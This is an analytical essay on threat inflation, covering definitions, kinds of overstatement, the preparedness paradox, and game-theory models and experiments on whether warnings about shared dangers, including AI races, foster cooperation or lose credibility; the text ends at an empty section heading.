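# Threat inflation as a means of securing cooperation, and its risks for AI governance

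## What threat inflation is and how to recognise it

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as more likely, more severe, nearer or more certain than the evidence available at the time warrants. Political scientists have studied it mainly in governments that wanted public backing for a war or a larger military. But leaders, scientists and officials have also warned of dangers to get people or states to act together when they would otherwise act separately. Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) have revived interest in that use, since many of them come with calls for companies and governments to hold back jointly. This raises the questions of whether a frightening message can bring rivals together and what harm it does if it overstates the danger.

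Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, identifies five benefits and five drawbacks of appeals to threats in American politics since Truman's 1947 campaign for aid to Greece and Turkey. A leader may gain national unity, support for measures against the threat, support for other measures tied to it, votes, and a way to signal to allies and adversaries. The drawbacks are that unity fades quickly, the public can turn hostile to minorities it associates with the enemy, the range of policies narrows, relations abroad suffer, and leaders can become trapped, because an alarm is very hard to lower once raised and opponents can use it for their own ends. The gain in unity is also unreliable. Rosenberg cites research in which a president's rise in approval after an external threat lasted as little as a week or two, and other research in which threats reduced polarisation only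 when they were vivid and politicians of both parties described them in the same way.

### Two definitions and their yardstick

*Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004), an article on how the US government won support for invading Iraq, gives four signs of threat inflation, any one of which is enough. The first is a claim outside the range that disinterested experts would find plausible. The second is a series of worst-case claims on largely unrelated questions, because an honest analyst would rarely reach the worst answer to all of them. (If an unbiased analyst's errors understate a threat as often as they overstate it, errors on six separate questions will all be overstatements about once in 64 times.) The third is a double standard in weighing intelligence, with alarming reports receiving less scrutiny. The fourth is circular argument, as when officials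 took Saddam Hussein's hostility as evidence of hidden weapons and the weapons as evidence of his hostility.

Thrall and Cramer, who edited the 2009 volume *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear*, define threat inflation more briefly as an effort by elites to create concern beyond "the scope and urgency that disinterested analysis would justify".

Both definitions compare a warning with what someone with no stake in the answer would conclude. Kaufmann assesses the claims and arguments and allows a range, so a cautious official can hold a view at the pessimistic end of expert opinion without inflating the threat. Thrall and Cramer assess how much concern the speaker is trying to create. Their definition therefore covers a campaign that makes only accurate statements but repeats them until the public is far more worried than it should be. It is harder to apply, however, because experts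 who agree on how likely a danger is may still disagree on how much people should worry about it. The word "effort" in their definition also implies a purpose, which Kaufmann's four signs do not require an observer to prove.

Neither definition settles who counts as disinterested, which is a problem in security matters. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions*, a chapter critical of American interventionism, points out that few people outside government have the means to find out where foreign missiles are, so most information about threats comes from officials or from analysts with ties to them. When no neutral expert is available, a set procedure can partly compensate. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets rules for US intelligence analysts in its *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts must not let a preferred policy shape a judgment, and they must consider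 rival explanations, separate evidence from assumption, and make clear the likelihood, timing and nature of what they expect. Readers can then check how an analyst reached a judgment, although it may still be wrong.

### Four things a speaker can overstate

A speaker can inflate a threat by overstating how probable the danger is, how severe, how near, or how firmly the evidence supports the estimate. In an invented example, a lake of meltwater sits behind a natural dam of rock and ice, above a valley that two countries share. Engineers have surveyed it and reported to both governments, and a minister in one of them gives a speech.

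| | What the engineers reported | What the minister said |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | About one chance in ten of a breach in the next twenty years | "The dam will probably fail." |
| Severity | About 3,000 homes flooded; 40,000 in the gloomiest of fifty model runs | "A breach will flood 40,000 homes." |
| Nearness | No breach for at least five years, because ice inside the dam has to thaw first | "It could go this spring." |
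| Certainty | Two surveys, ten years apart; low confidence in the figures | "We have measured the risk, and we know it is one in ten." |

Overstatements of probability and severity multiply. The engineers' figures, a 10 per cent chance of losing 3,000 homes, give an expected loss of 300 homes. A listener who takes the minister's "probably" to mean 60 per cent and believes the figure of 40,000 would put the expected loss at 24,000. The minister has multiplied the probability by six and the severity by about thirteen, and so the expected loss by eighty.

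Nearness and certainty do not change that sum, but they affect the choice of response. If the dam cannot fail for five years, the two governments have time to survey it again. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, a deliberately sceptical checklist for military officers who assess threats, treats waiting as an option that officials should weigh, even though it is awkward for a politician to defend. Saying that the dam could fail this spring removes that option. Overstated certainty removes the reason for another survey, and it is the hardest of the four to notice because the minister gives the same correct figure as the engineers, one in ten. The ODNI rules guard against this by requiring analysts to treat the likelihood of an event separately from their confidence in the judgment, and they forbid putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

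### Emphasis, error, exaggeration and lying

The minister could have arrived at the figure of 40,000 homes in several ways. It would have been selective emphasis to say, truthfully, that one of the engineers' models showed 40,000 homes under water, but leave out the other forty-nine. The Cato Institute chapter gives the example of someone who warns skiers on a gentle New Hampshire slope about avalanches by describing burials in the Canadian Rockies. The warning contains no lie, but it leaves out how remote the danger is. The minister may instead have misread the report, which is sincere error. Changing the engineers' "could" to "will" is exaggeration. Announcing a new crack in the dam, while knowing that nobody has found one, is a lie.

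In *Why Leaders Lie* (2011), the political scientist Mearsheimer distinguishes lying, spin and honest error by what the speaker believes. A liar states what he knows or suspects to be false and hopes that others will accept it. Someone who "spins" stresses the convenient facts and plays down the rest. An honest mistake is not a lie, however large. But Mearsheimer also counts it as lying to arrange true facts so that listeners reach a conclusion the speaker knows to be false, so selective emphasis can still be lying. On this view, a minister lies if he quotes the gloomiest model in the hope that people in the valley will take it for the forecast. In *The Bodyguard of Lies*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin identifies a gap in the definition by asking about a speaker who gives an assurance without any idea whether it is true. Such a speaker may not suspect that the claim is false, but a warning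 about danger given this way plainly overstates certainty.

Mearsheimer calls the kind of lie most relevant here fearmongering. In a passage quoted in The Brooklyn Rail's *Deception Points* (2011), he says leaders turn to it when they think they see a serious threat that the public does not see and could not be made to see by honest argument, so they deceive the public for its own good. Because the fearmonger in this account believes in the danger, showing that a leader exaggerated a threat does not prove that there was no threat. *Deception Points* finds this account of motives too generous because it leaves out business interests and the pursuit of power. Mearsheimer does recognise selfish lies, but chose not to study them. He is more critical of fearmongering's effects, which Coffey (2011), in a review with the same title as Mearsheimer's book, *Why Leaders Lie*, summarises as a political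 culture of dishonesty, a higher risk of disasters abroad, and lost support once people discover the deception.

It is often impossible to prove a speaker's motive. Rosenberg reserves "threat inflation" for knowing exaggeration and uses "threat emphasis" for sincere alarm, but concedes that an observer who does not know the speaker's intentions will struggle to tell them apart. Contributors to Thrall and Cramer's book disagreed even about Iraq, as Kreps noted in a 2011 review. Kaufmann and Cramer saw deliberate inflation, while Robert Jervis saw a plausible misreading of ambiguous evidence. If threat inflation is instead defined by how the message compares with the evidence, there is no need to prove motive. A sincere but careless warning then also counts as inflated, and whether the speaker is to blame is a separate question.

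### Judging a warning by the evidence of its time

Whether a threat was inflated depends on the evidence available when the claim was made. Suppose the dam holds for twenty years. That fits the engineers' estimate, which gave it a 90 per cent chance of holding, but it hardly refutes the minister. Someone who put the risk of a break at 60 per cent still gave the dam a 40 per cent chance of holding, so a quiet twenty years is only two and a quarter times as likely on the engineers' estimate as on the minister's. If the dam breaks, the minister will seem to have been right, but will still have had no grounds for saying "probably".

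People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* replicates a 1988 experiment by Baron and Hershey, who found that people rate the same decision more highly when it turns out well. According to Mearsheimer, publics judge deception in much the same way, so a leader who lied about a foreign policy suffers little if the policy works and is punished mainly for the failure if it doesn't. Specialists make this mistake too. Stigler calls Kennedy's alarm over Soviet missiles in Cuba misplaced because the United States later lived through decades of a far larger Soviet arsenal. But Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even, and at those odds peace was at least as likely as war, so the fact that peace held does not show that his alarm was misplaced.

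Meyer (2016), in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*, counts an overreaction or underreaction as a failure only if the people responsible could have avoided it with the knowledge and means they had. Meyer includes this condition to guard against hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know what happened to overestimate what anyone could have known beforehand.

A warning can also seem false because the precautions it prompted worked. If the two governments drain the lake, no flood comes, and the valley may conclude that there was never any danger. This is called the preparedness paradox. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, explained in NPR's *'The Devil Never Sleeps' makes the case for disaster preparedness* (2022) that the better people prepare, the less destruction they see, and the more they wonder why they went to the trouble. *Mechanics of pandemics*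 describes how this happens with a severe disease. Where many patients need intensive care and beds are few, a government has to keep infections very low to stop the hospitals from filling up. Most people then know nobody who is ill, so they don't have the experience that would have convinced them. People also get little credit for preventing a disaster, which Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet’s Paradox* (2025) illustrates by asking how much the captain of the Titanic would have received for avoiding the iceberg.

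The paradox is also a convenient excuse for anyone whose warning did not come true, because they can claim that the warning prevented the harm. This claim is credible only if people took precautions that could have prevented the harm, and it is much stronger if places that took fewer precautions fared worse.

Speakers also understate dangers. Meyer lists the attacks of September 11 and the financial crisis of 2008 as cases of underreaction, and holds that nobody knows whether underreaction or overreaction is more common. Rosenberg judges that politicians can suffer far more for seeming to underestimate a threat than for overestimating it, which pushes them towards alarm. By contrast, the Cato Institute chapter suggests that a danger may provoke little response when the remedy would burden a few people heavily and benefit everyone else slightly. A listener who habitually discounts every alarm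 will therefore make mistakes too, and Kreps cautions that scholars who reason from Iraq alone may see threat inflation more often than it occurs.

### A rival's threat and a common threat

Both countries below the lake would gain from a tunnel to drain it, but each would gain more if the other paid, and if both reason that way nobody digs. This is a collective-action problem, in which all would gain from cooperating but each is tempted not to. The Cato Institute chapter, following the economist Mancur Olson, traces it to goods that nobody can stop others from enjoying and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for the next. Safety from the flood is such a good. Within a country, the government can solve the problem by taxing everyone. States have no authority above them that could tax them all, so something else has to change what each side wants or expects. A shared belief about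 a danger might do this.

A threat's effect on cooperation depends largely on whether it is presented as common or as coming from a rival. A common threat would harm all the parties whose cooperation the speaker seeks. A threat from a rival gives the people on one side a reason to unite against the other. The same facts can often be used to describe either kind. Suppose the minister blames the neighbouring country's mines for weakening the dam. The danger to the homes is unchanged, but the speech now rallies one country against the other and makes it harder to dig a tunnel that needs both countries' cooperation. Such talk can also feed what Rosenberg and others call a security dilemma, in which each side arms itself against moves that the other regards as defensive.

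Kaufmann, Thrall and Cramer, and Mearsheimer wrote mostly about threats from rivals, and about leaders addressing their own publics. Their definitions apply fairly easily to shared threats, but their evidence that fear mobilises people may not. Rosenberg finds, in two present-day cases, that threat politics over China is becoming more useful and more dangerous, while emphasising the threat from climate change has too often failed to produce the action its advocates wanted.

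## How belief in a shared danger changes the incentive to cooperate

Suppose two evenly matched countries are each deciding whether to race ahead with a new technology. Racing is worth 3 to a country that does it, but each racer adds a 10 per cent chance of a disaster in which each country would lose D. If both hold back, each gets zero. If only one races, it can expect 3 − 0.1D, and the other can expect −0.1D because it shares the danger but not the benefit. If both race, each can expect 3 − 0.2D.

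A country that races gains 3 but adds 0.1D to its own expected losses and 0.1D to the other country's. It therefore does better by racing whenever D is below 30, whatever the other country does. If both race, each gains 3 but loses 0.2D, so when D is above 15, both end up worse off than if neither had raced. Between 15 and 30, the countries face a collective-action problem. At D = 20, for example, a country gains 1 by racing, but if both race, each loses 1. Below 15, both countries gain even if both race. Above 30, each country does best by holding back, even if it expects the other to race, and neither needs a treaty to make it do so.

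Governments act on what they believe D to be. If both believe it is 20, they race. If a scientist persuades both that it is 40, they stop racing, and the shared belief serves as a coordination device. If only one government believes the scientist, the other keeps racing. A warning that raises both governments' estimates from 16 to 28 will alarm them but won't change what they do, because racing is still the better choice for each at 28.

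### The value of getting ahead

So far the example has assumed that neither country cares who comes first. Now assume that a country racing alone gains a lead worth 4 and the country left behind loses 4. If both race, neither gets ahead. Racing now gains a country an extra 4 if the other holds back and avoids a loss of 4 if the other races, so a country does better by racing until D reaches 70, rather than 30. The table shows what a racer can expect, compared with zero if both countries hold back.

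| D | Racing alone, no lead at stake | Racing alone, lead at stake | Each country if both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 5 | −1 |
| 40 | −1 | 3 | −5 |
| 80 | −5 | −1 | −13 |

When there was no lead to win, fear was enough to stop the race at D = 40. With a lead at stake, a country gains 3 by racing alone at that level of D, so both race and each loses 5. At D = 80, a country no longer gains by racing alone, even with a lead at stake. Fear of a common danger removes the temptation to race only if it outweighs the value of getting ahead, which includes the value of not being left behind.

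*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) attributes the difficulty of slowing an AI race to impatience, the harm racers do to others, and the contest for the prize. The example leaves out impatience but separates the other two. Harm to the other country raises the level of D at which racing stops from 15 to 30, and the contest raises it to 70.

A warning about a powerful technology may also make the lead look more valuable. Suppose a speaker persuades both governments that D is 80 rather than 40, and they infer that such a dangerous technology must also be worth more to whoever gets it first. If they now value the lead at 8 instead of 4, a lone racer can expect 3 + 8 − 8 = 3, the same as before the warning.

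Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same link between power and danger. They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, would give a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also when its makers would be most likely to lose control of it. A race to build it would also give rivals reason to attack before it was finished. They conclude that well-informed states should prefer mutual restraint. But this follows only if governments give the added danger more weight than the added military advantage, and a government confident of keeping control may not.

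### Keeping a truce and stopping a race

In the example, each racer adds its own 10 per cent, so a country can always halve the danger by dropping out of a two-way race. That may be too optimistic. Suppose instead that the chance of disaster is 20 per cent whether one country races or both do. A country that expects its rival to race now gets 3 − 0.2D by racing and −4 − 0.2D by holding back. The danger is the same either way, so racing is better by 7 however terrible the disaster would be. If the country expects its rival to hold back, racing would create the danger, so above D = 35 it prefers to hold back too. Under this assumption, fear of disaster can lead the two countries to hold back only if each expects the other to do the same.

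*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. In the model, the winner takes nearly everything and the loser suffers any disaster anyway. The disaster therefore cancels out of each side's decision whether to race, and a worse disaster deters neither side. Tan expects that even a smaller AI disaster during the race would not slow it.

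*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) seems to contradict this. In its model, cooperation becomes more stable once both countries think the costs of AGI exceed the advantage of having it first, though they may still race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise concludes that adding cumulative risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation. Much of the disagreement comes from the models' different starting points. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the countries choose before the race begins, while in Tan's they are already racing and assume the rival will accelerate.

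*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, and each state's choice depends on how bad it thinks that would be. If the states are evenly matched in a winner-takes-all contest, with moderate uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that both race when they think losing control would be less than about 0.8 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Between 0.8 and 2.2 times, each pauses if it expects the other to. Above 2.2, each pauses whatever the other does. Halving the uncertainty raises those thresholds to about 1.6 and 8.9, because a state that cuts corners can then be surer of winning. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up.

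The 15 per cent figure is an assumption based on surveys of AI researchers. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model also assumes that both states know how much harm a loss of control would cause. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for future work, although a warning has to overcome those differences.

### Groups with money to lose

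Laboratory experiments show how people behave when they know the exact size of a shared danger. In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each of them €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay nothing, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the group collected €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they had a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of losing it, depending on the group. Five of the ten groups facing a 90 per cent risk reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent.

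When the risk of loss was 10 per cent, it made sense for groups to fail. A player who paid a fair share of €20 would have €20 left, while players in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep €36 each. At 50 per cent the two amounts were equal. At 90 per cent, players in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep only €4 each, yet half the groups still fell short. A large and undisputed danger was not enough to make these groups coordinate, even though every member would have gained from success.

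Later researchers have varied the design. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeats the 90 per cent version and compares it with games in which players start with between €20 and €60. Poorer players contributed more than their share. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected, although this had no effect on genuine free riders.

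Milinski's players knew the target, but in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when players don't. They gave each member of a ten-person group ten chips worth 10 cents each and ten worth €1 each. Every chip contributed returned 5 cents to each member, but if the group contributed too few, everyone lost €15. When players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, nearly all groups reached it, and they did about as well when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed and groups were almost certain to incur the loss.

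The payoffs explain the collapse. When the threshold is known, a fair share of 15 chips costs a player €6 and, if the others contribute theirs, prevents a loss of €15. When the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the player who gives it, or 20 cents including the 5-cent return on the chip. Players therefore again have an incentive to keep their €1 chips and let others contribute, even though each chip given would bring the ten players €2 in total.

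By the same arithmetic, an extra €1 chip repays the giver once the range is narrower than about 16 chips. In a further experiment, reported in *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups often cooperated when the range was narrow enough. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups that face an uncertain threshold still cooperate somewhat more than groups that face no threshold.

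None of these games offers a prize for getting ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Their players raced in pairs, choosing in each round between a safe step and an unsafe one that was 50 per cent longer and paid more. Unsafe steps raised a player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Players took the unsafe step about as often when the maximum was 90 per cent as when it was 60. They took it more often after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. Players could not pass the danger on to others, yet it influenced them less than the state of the race did. The researchers found the effects of the opponent's move and of falling behind by exploring the data after their main predictions had failed, so these effects need confirming.

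### The boys at Robbers Cave

The best-known evidence that a shared problem can reconcile enemies comes from a summer camp. In 1954 the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys, aged about eleven and strangers to one another, to Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. They kept the boys in two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, and then had them compete in a tournament for prizes. The boys traded insults, burned flags and raided each other's cabins. Shared meals did not help. The staff then staged problems that neither group could solve alone, including a water supply failure and a truck that would not start. After several of these, the hostility had faded enough that most of the boys wanted to go home on the same bus.

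Of these problems, only the water failure was much like a common danger. At an earlier camp, in 1949, Sherif had tried giving the boys a common enemy by having both groups play softball together against an outside team. This united them for a while, but Sherif thought little of the method because it ends one conflict by making another larger.

Gina Perry, a psychologist and writer, went through Sherif's papers and traced some of the boys for *The Lost Boys* (2018). She describes a 1953 camp in New York State that Sherif never fully reported. The boys there had made friends before the staff divided them, and they stayed friendly even when the staff damaged their belongings so that each group would blame the other. Sherif called the study off. At Robbers Cave he kept the groups apart from the start, and Perry shows that the staff encouraged the hostility.

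Her criticism mainly concerns Sherif's claim that competition by itself made the boys enemies, but it also weakens his account of their reconciliation. The adults who had stirred up the quarrel were by then working to end it. Sherif did not leave another pair of groups to make peace on their own, so nobody can tell how much of the reconciliation came from the broken truck.

### From students and campers to states

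The boys could see that the truck had stopped and that it started when everyone pulled. The students knew the exact odds, and no player could threaten another. Governments, however, usually have to argue about whether the danger exists, what would avert it and who is cheating. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which conditions help or hinder cooperation than about how often states would succeed.

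Governments also answer to people at home. In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, Milinski divided 18 players into six "countries" of three. *Humans Choose Representatives Who Enforce Cooperation in Social Dilemmas through Extortion* (2016), by Milinski and colleagues, reported that players who could vote out their representatives tended to elect selfish ones. These representatives paid too little, and fairer players made up almost all the difference. The groups did avoid disaster, but some members paid less than others, which is perhaps closer to real diplomacy than the equal shares of the original game.

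Cooperation becomes harder as the number of parties grows. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) explains that in a standard model of climate treaties, at most three countries join, because the rest do better by benefiting from the treaty without joining. Better treaty design can increase the number that join.

Unlike players who meet only once, states can punish cheating. Suppose the countries in the example with a lead at stake choose again every year, and if either races, both race from then on. At D = 40, a cheat gains 3 in the first year and loses 5 in every later year, so restraint pays for any country that values next year's results at least three-eighths as much as this year's. At D = 20, the cheat gains 5 and then loses only 1 a year, so the required fraction rises to five-sixths. Greater fear can thus support an agreement even when it is too weak to remove the temptation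 to cheat. Harstad describes this threat of a return to business as usual as a common way to model self-enforcing treaties. The threat works only if the others notice the cheating, since they will keep their promises until they do.

### When competitors learn more

Knowing about a rival does not always make a race safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses how much speed to give up for safety. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. The danger rises with enmity, which is how much teams mind a rival's success, and usually with the number of teams.

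The chance of disaster also rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's skill. Suppose two teams each regard a rival's success as no better than disaster, and skill varies over a range twice as wide as the advantage a team could get by abandoning safety altogether. The formulas then give no chance of disaster if neither team knows its own skill or its rival's. If each knows only its own, the chance is one in three, because a team that knows it is weak skimps on safety. If each knows both teams' skill, the chance is about 42 per cent, because teams that know they are close skimp on safety to get ahead.

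In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so a small lead improves a state's chances but doesn't guarantee victory. Openness then makes states compete harder if they find they are close and relax if they find they are far apart. When luck matters a lot, the calming effect is stronger and openness is safer than secrecy. When small leads are nearly decisive and enmity is high, Armstrong and colleagues' result holds again. Hostility also matters in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which finds that if rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

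These models are less informative about what happens when competitors learn about the danger itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues do show that a race becomes safer, or at least no more dangerous, as the average harm a disaster would do to the states increases. But warnings about a technology often suggest that success is close and certain, and in their model that belief usually makes states take more risks.

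Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the United States then spent heavily on building one. Emery-Xu and colleagues caution that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can make a race more dangerous.

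Openness also helps when rivals can respond to what they see. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster is possible whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety. Suppose profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms raced, and safety advances at half the racing speed. Keeping pace with safety would reduce profit growth by 5 percentage points, so both firms would gain from doing so once the effective risk of disaster from racing exceeded 5 per cent a year. They might still race, however. When the risk is low, the firms always end up racing. At intermediate levels, they may settle into either racing or keeping pace with safety, and at high levels they no longer both race at full speed.

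Fudenberg and Koh then let the firms hide new capabilities until they deploy them. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can react, which makes cheating more attractive and a slower pace harder to sustain.

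## When exaggeration helps cooperation and when listeners discount it

Most governments cannot measure a global danger themselves, so they learn about it from scientists, campaigners and the press. Some of these sources want governments to cooperate however large or small the danger is. Economists use the term cheap talk for a statement that the speaker can make as easily when it is false as when it is true. Most warnings are cheap talk, so a sensible listener considers what the speaker would have said if the danger were mild.

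### A false report that leaves everyone better off

In the previous section, with no lead at stake, a scientist stopped a race by persuading both governments that a disaster would cause each of them a loss of 40 rather than 20. If the true loss is 20, the false report leaves both countries better off. But it harms them if the true loss is 10, because both would have gained from racing.

The economists Hong and Zhao (2014) model this possibility in *Information Manipulation and Climate Agreements*. The model has an international news medium, many identical countries and a climate agreement that each country may join. The damage from climate change is either modest or huge. The medium knows which, but the countries know only the odds. After the medium reports, the countries revise their beliefs and decide whether to join. As in the standard model of climate treaties, free riding keeps membership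 too low.

If the damage is modest but the medium makes it sound worse, countries become too pessimistic and more of them join. Global welfare rises because the pessimism offsets some of the free riding. Hong and Zhao call this an "ex post" benefit because they assess it after fixing the true state of the climate.

When the damage is huge, countries don't fully believe the medium because they know it would also have sounded the alarm over modest damage, so fewer join than if it had a record of honesty. Before anyone knows how bad the damage is, manipulation may therefore raise or lower both expected membership and expected welfare.

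Suppose ten countries face a 20 per cent chance of huge damage and otherwise face modest damage. If the medium is honest, the countries are certain of huge damage one time in five and certain of modest damage the rest of the time. If it always gives the same warning, they learn nothing and still believe the chance of huge damage is 20 per cent. Their average belief is 20 per cent in both cases, because exaggeration can't raise the average belief of listeners who understand what the medium is doing. It only makes them more worried when the damage is modest and less worried when it is huge. Whether this raises or lowers membership depends on how many countries join at each level of belief.

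| Countries that join when sure of modest damage | When they put huge damage at 20% | When sure of huge damage | Average members, honest medium | Average members, constant alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

Constant alarm helps if a little worry is enough to bring most countries in, but it ruins the agreement if countries join only when they are nearly sure of the danger. In the middle row, average membership doesn't change, but only two countries instead of ten join when the damage is huge, so the world is probably worse off.

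In this example the medium keeps good news from people, but it never makes them think the danger is more likely than the original odds. *Media bias and the climate issue*, Hong and Zhao's plainer account of their work (2014), likewise describes the bias in their model as suppressing information the medium has.

### How quickly belief falls

So far there has been one medium, but public debate has many speakers, some more careful than others. Suppose again that the chance of severe danger is 20 per cent. Honest speakers warn only when the danger is severe, but a share *s* of speakers always warn. A listener who hears a warning and can't tell which kind of speaker gave it should put the chance of severe danger at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8*s*). Suppose too that countries cooperate only if they put that chance at 40 per cent or more.

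| Share who always warn | How often a warning comes | Belief after a warning | How often countries cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| 0.375 | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 33% | never |
| 1 | 100% | 20% | never |

Exaggeration works up to a share of 0.375, with countries cooperating whenever the danger is severe and often when it isn't. Just above that share, they stop cooperating altogether, and even an honest speaker with good evidence of severe danger can't persuade them.

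Nobody controls *s*, so campaigners face a collective-action problem of their own. One more campaigner who exaggerates may win some support today and hardly changes what listeners think of warnings in general, but if enough campaigners reason this way, they use up the trust they all rely on.

Listeners also respond to the share of speakers they think exaggerate, even if that estimate is wrong. If only one speaker in ten always warns but the public thinks half do, honest warnings fail just as they would if half did. Accusing speakers of exaggeration can therefore do as much damage as exaggerating. Listeners tolerate more exaggeration when they have other evidence of the threat. If they initially put the chance that the threat is real at 30 per cent instead of 20, cooperation survives until about 64 per cent of speakers always warn.

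### Experts whom nobody believes

Listeners can discount even a well-meaning speaker. Colo and Pommey (2026), in *Communication Failure*, model an expert who wants only the best total outcome for all countries. Each country chooses how much to emit, and its emissions benefit that country but harm all of them. Only the expert knows how severe the harm is.

Each country counts only the harm to itself, while the expert counts the harm to everyone. With five identical countries, she wants each to act as if the harm were five times what it suffers. Suppose the harm to each country could be anything from 1 to 9, with every value equally likely, so that countries expect 5 before she speaks. Even if she finds that the harm is only 1, she wants them to act as if it were 5. The countries realise that no finding would give her a reason to make them less worried than they already are, so they ignore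 her.

Under fairly mild assumptions, communication fails whenever the harm countries expect beforehand is no more than the mildest possible harm multiplied by the number of countries. With fifty countries, they would have to expect more than fifty times the mildest possible harm for communication to have any chance of succeeding. A narrow range of possible harm also makes failure more likely, because the mildest case is then close to what countries already expect. So an expert can lose credibility as the science becomes more settled. This does not contradict Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, in which uncertainty about the threshold was harmful, rather than uncertainty about the size of the loss.

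Colo and Pommey also compare experts with different loyalties. An expert who sides with the countries most exposed to harm is easier to believe than one who weighs all countries equally, and one who sides with the least exposed countries is hardest to believe. They suggest that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, is closest to this last type because of where its members come from.

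In their view, real experts tell the truth, but the situation leads people to ignore it. They think the model best fits the late 1980s and early 1990s, when the public had heard that climate scientists agreed but had no way to check. They cite laboratory and survey experiments in which a speaker's credibility depended on whether listeners thought the speaker was an expert and shared their interests, while party and ideology had no further effect. These results support their claim that interests affect credibility, but not their more distinctive prediction that experts lose credibility as the number of countries grows.

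Real audiences are more varied than five identical countries. *The Strategic Manipulation of Asymmetric Climate Conflicts* (Park 2016) models countries that face different amounts of damage. In that model, a scientist's alarming messages work only for certain types of country and otherwise communicate nothing. Some speakers also want to discourage action, and Melnick, a political scientist, models interest groups that misreport climate risk for that purpose. Because governments learn from one another's policies, misreporting in one country can mislead others. A listener who uses the formula above to discount alarms but not reassurances will end up too calm.

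### Reports that others can check

The results change if the expert cannot make things up. In *Information disclosure and dynamic climate agreements*, Vosooghi and Caparrós (2022) assume that outsiders would notice if a body like the IPCC invented findings, and that its reputation would suffer badly, so it can only publish what it has found or say nothing.

Countries know that the panel wants deeper cuts in emissions, so they take its silence as a sign that the damage is low. If they are sure the panel knows the true damage, it has to publish everything. Suppose it stayed silent whenever the damage was below average. Countries would then lower their estimate when they heard nothing, and the panel would want to publish any finding above the new estimate. Silence would then suggest even less damage, so countries would lower their estimate again, and this would repeat until the panel withheld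 nothing.

If the panel may not have learned the truth, countries cannot be sure why it is silent, so it can conceal some good news. If damage is measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and expected beforehand to be 0.5, the paper's formula implies that a panel with a 75 per cent chance of knowing the truth publishes any figure above one-third and conceals the rest. Such a panel would publish a figure of 0.4 even though countries would do less as a result, because silence would lead them to assume one-third and do even less. A panel with a 99 per cent chance of knowing the truth conceals only figures below about 0.09.

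Vosooghi and Caparrós conclude that governments suspicious of the panel should pay for more research, since a panel known to be well informed can hide less. Colo and Pommey object that the model largely assumes away the credibility problem, because climate experts often lack evidence that their audience can verify. In practice, credibility depends on whether someone the audience trusts can check the claim. A government with its own climate scientists is better able to do this than a voter, and listeners are less likely to discount a claim about data that rival laboratories also hold than one that depends on a single group's model.

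### Paying to be believed

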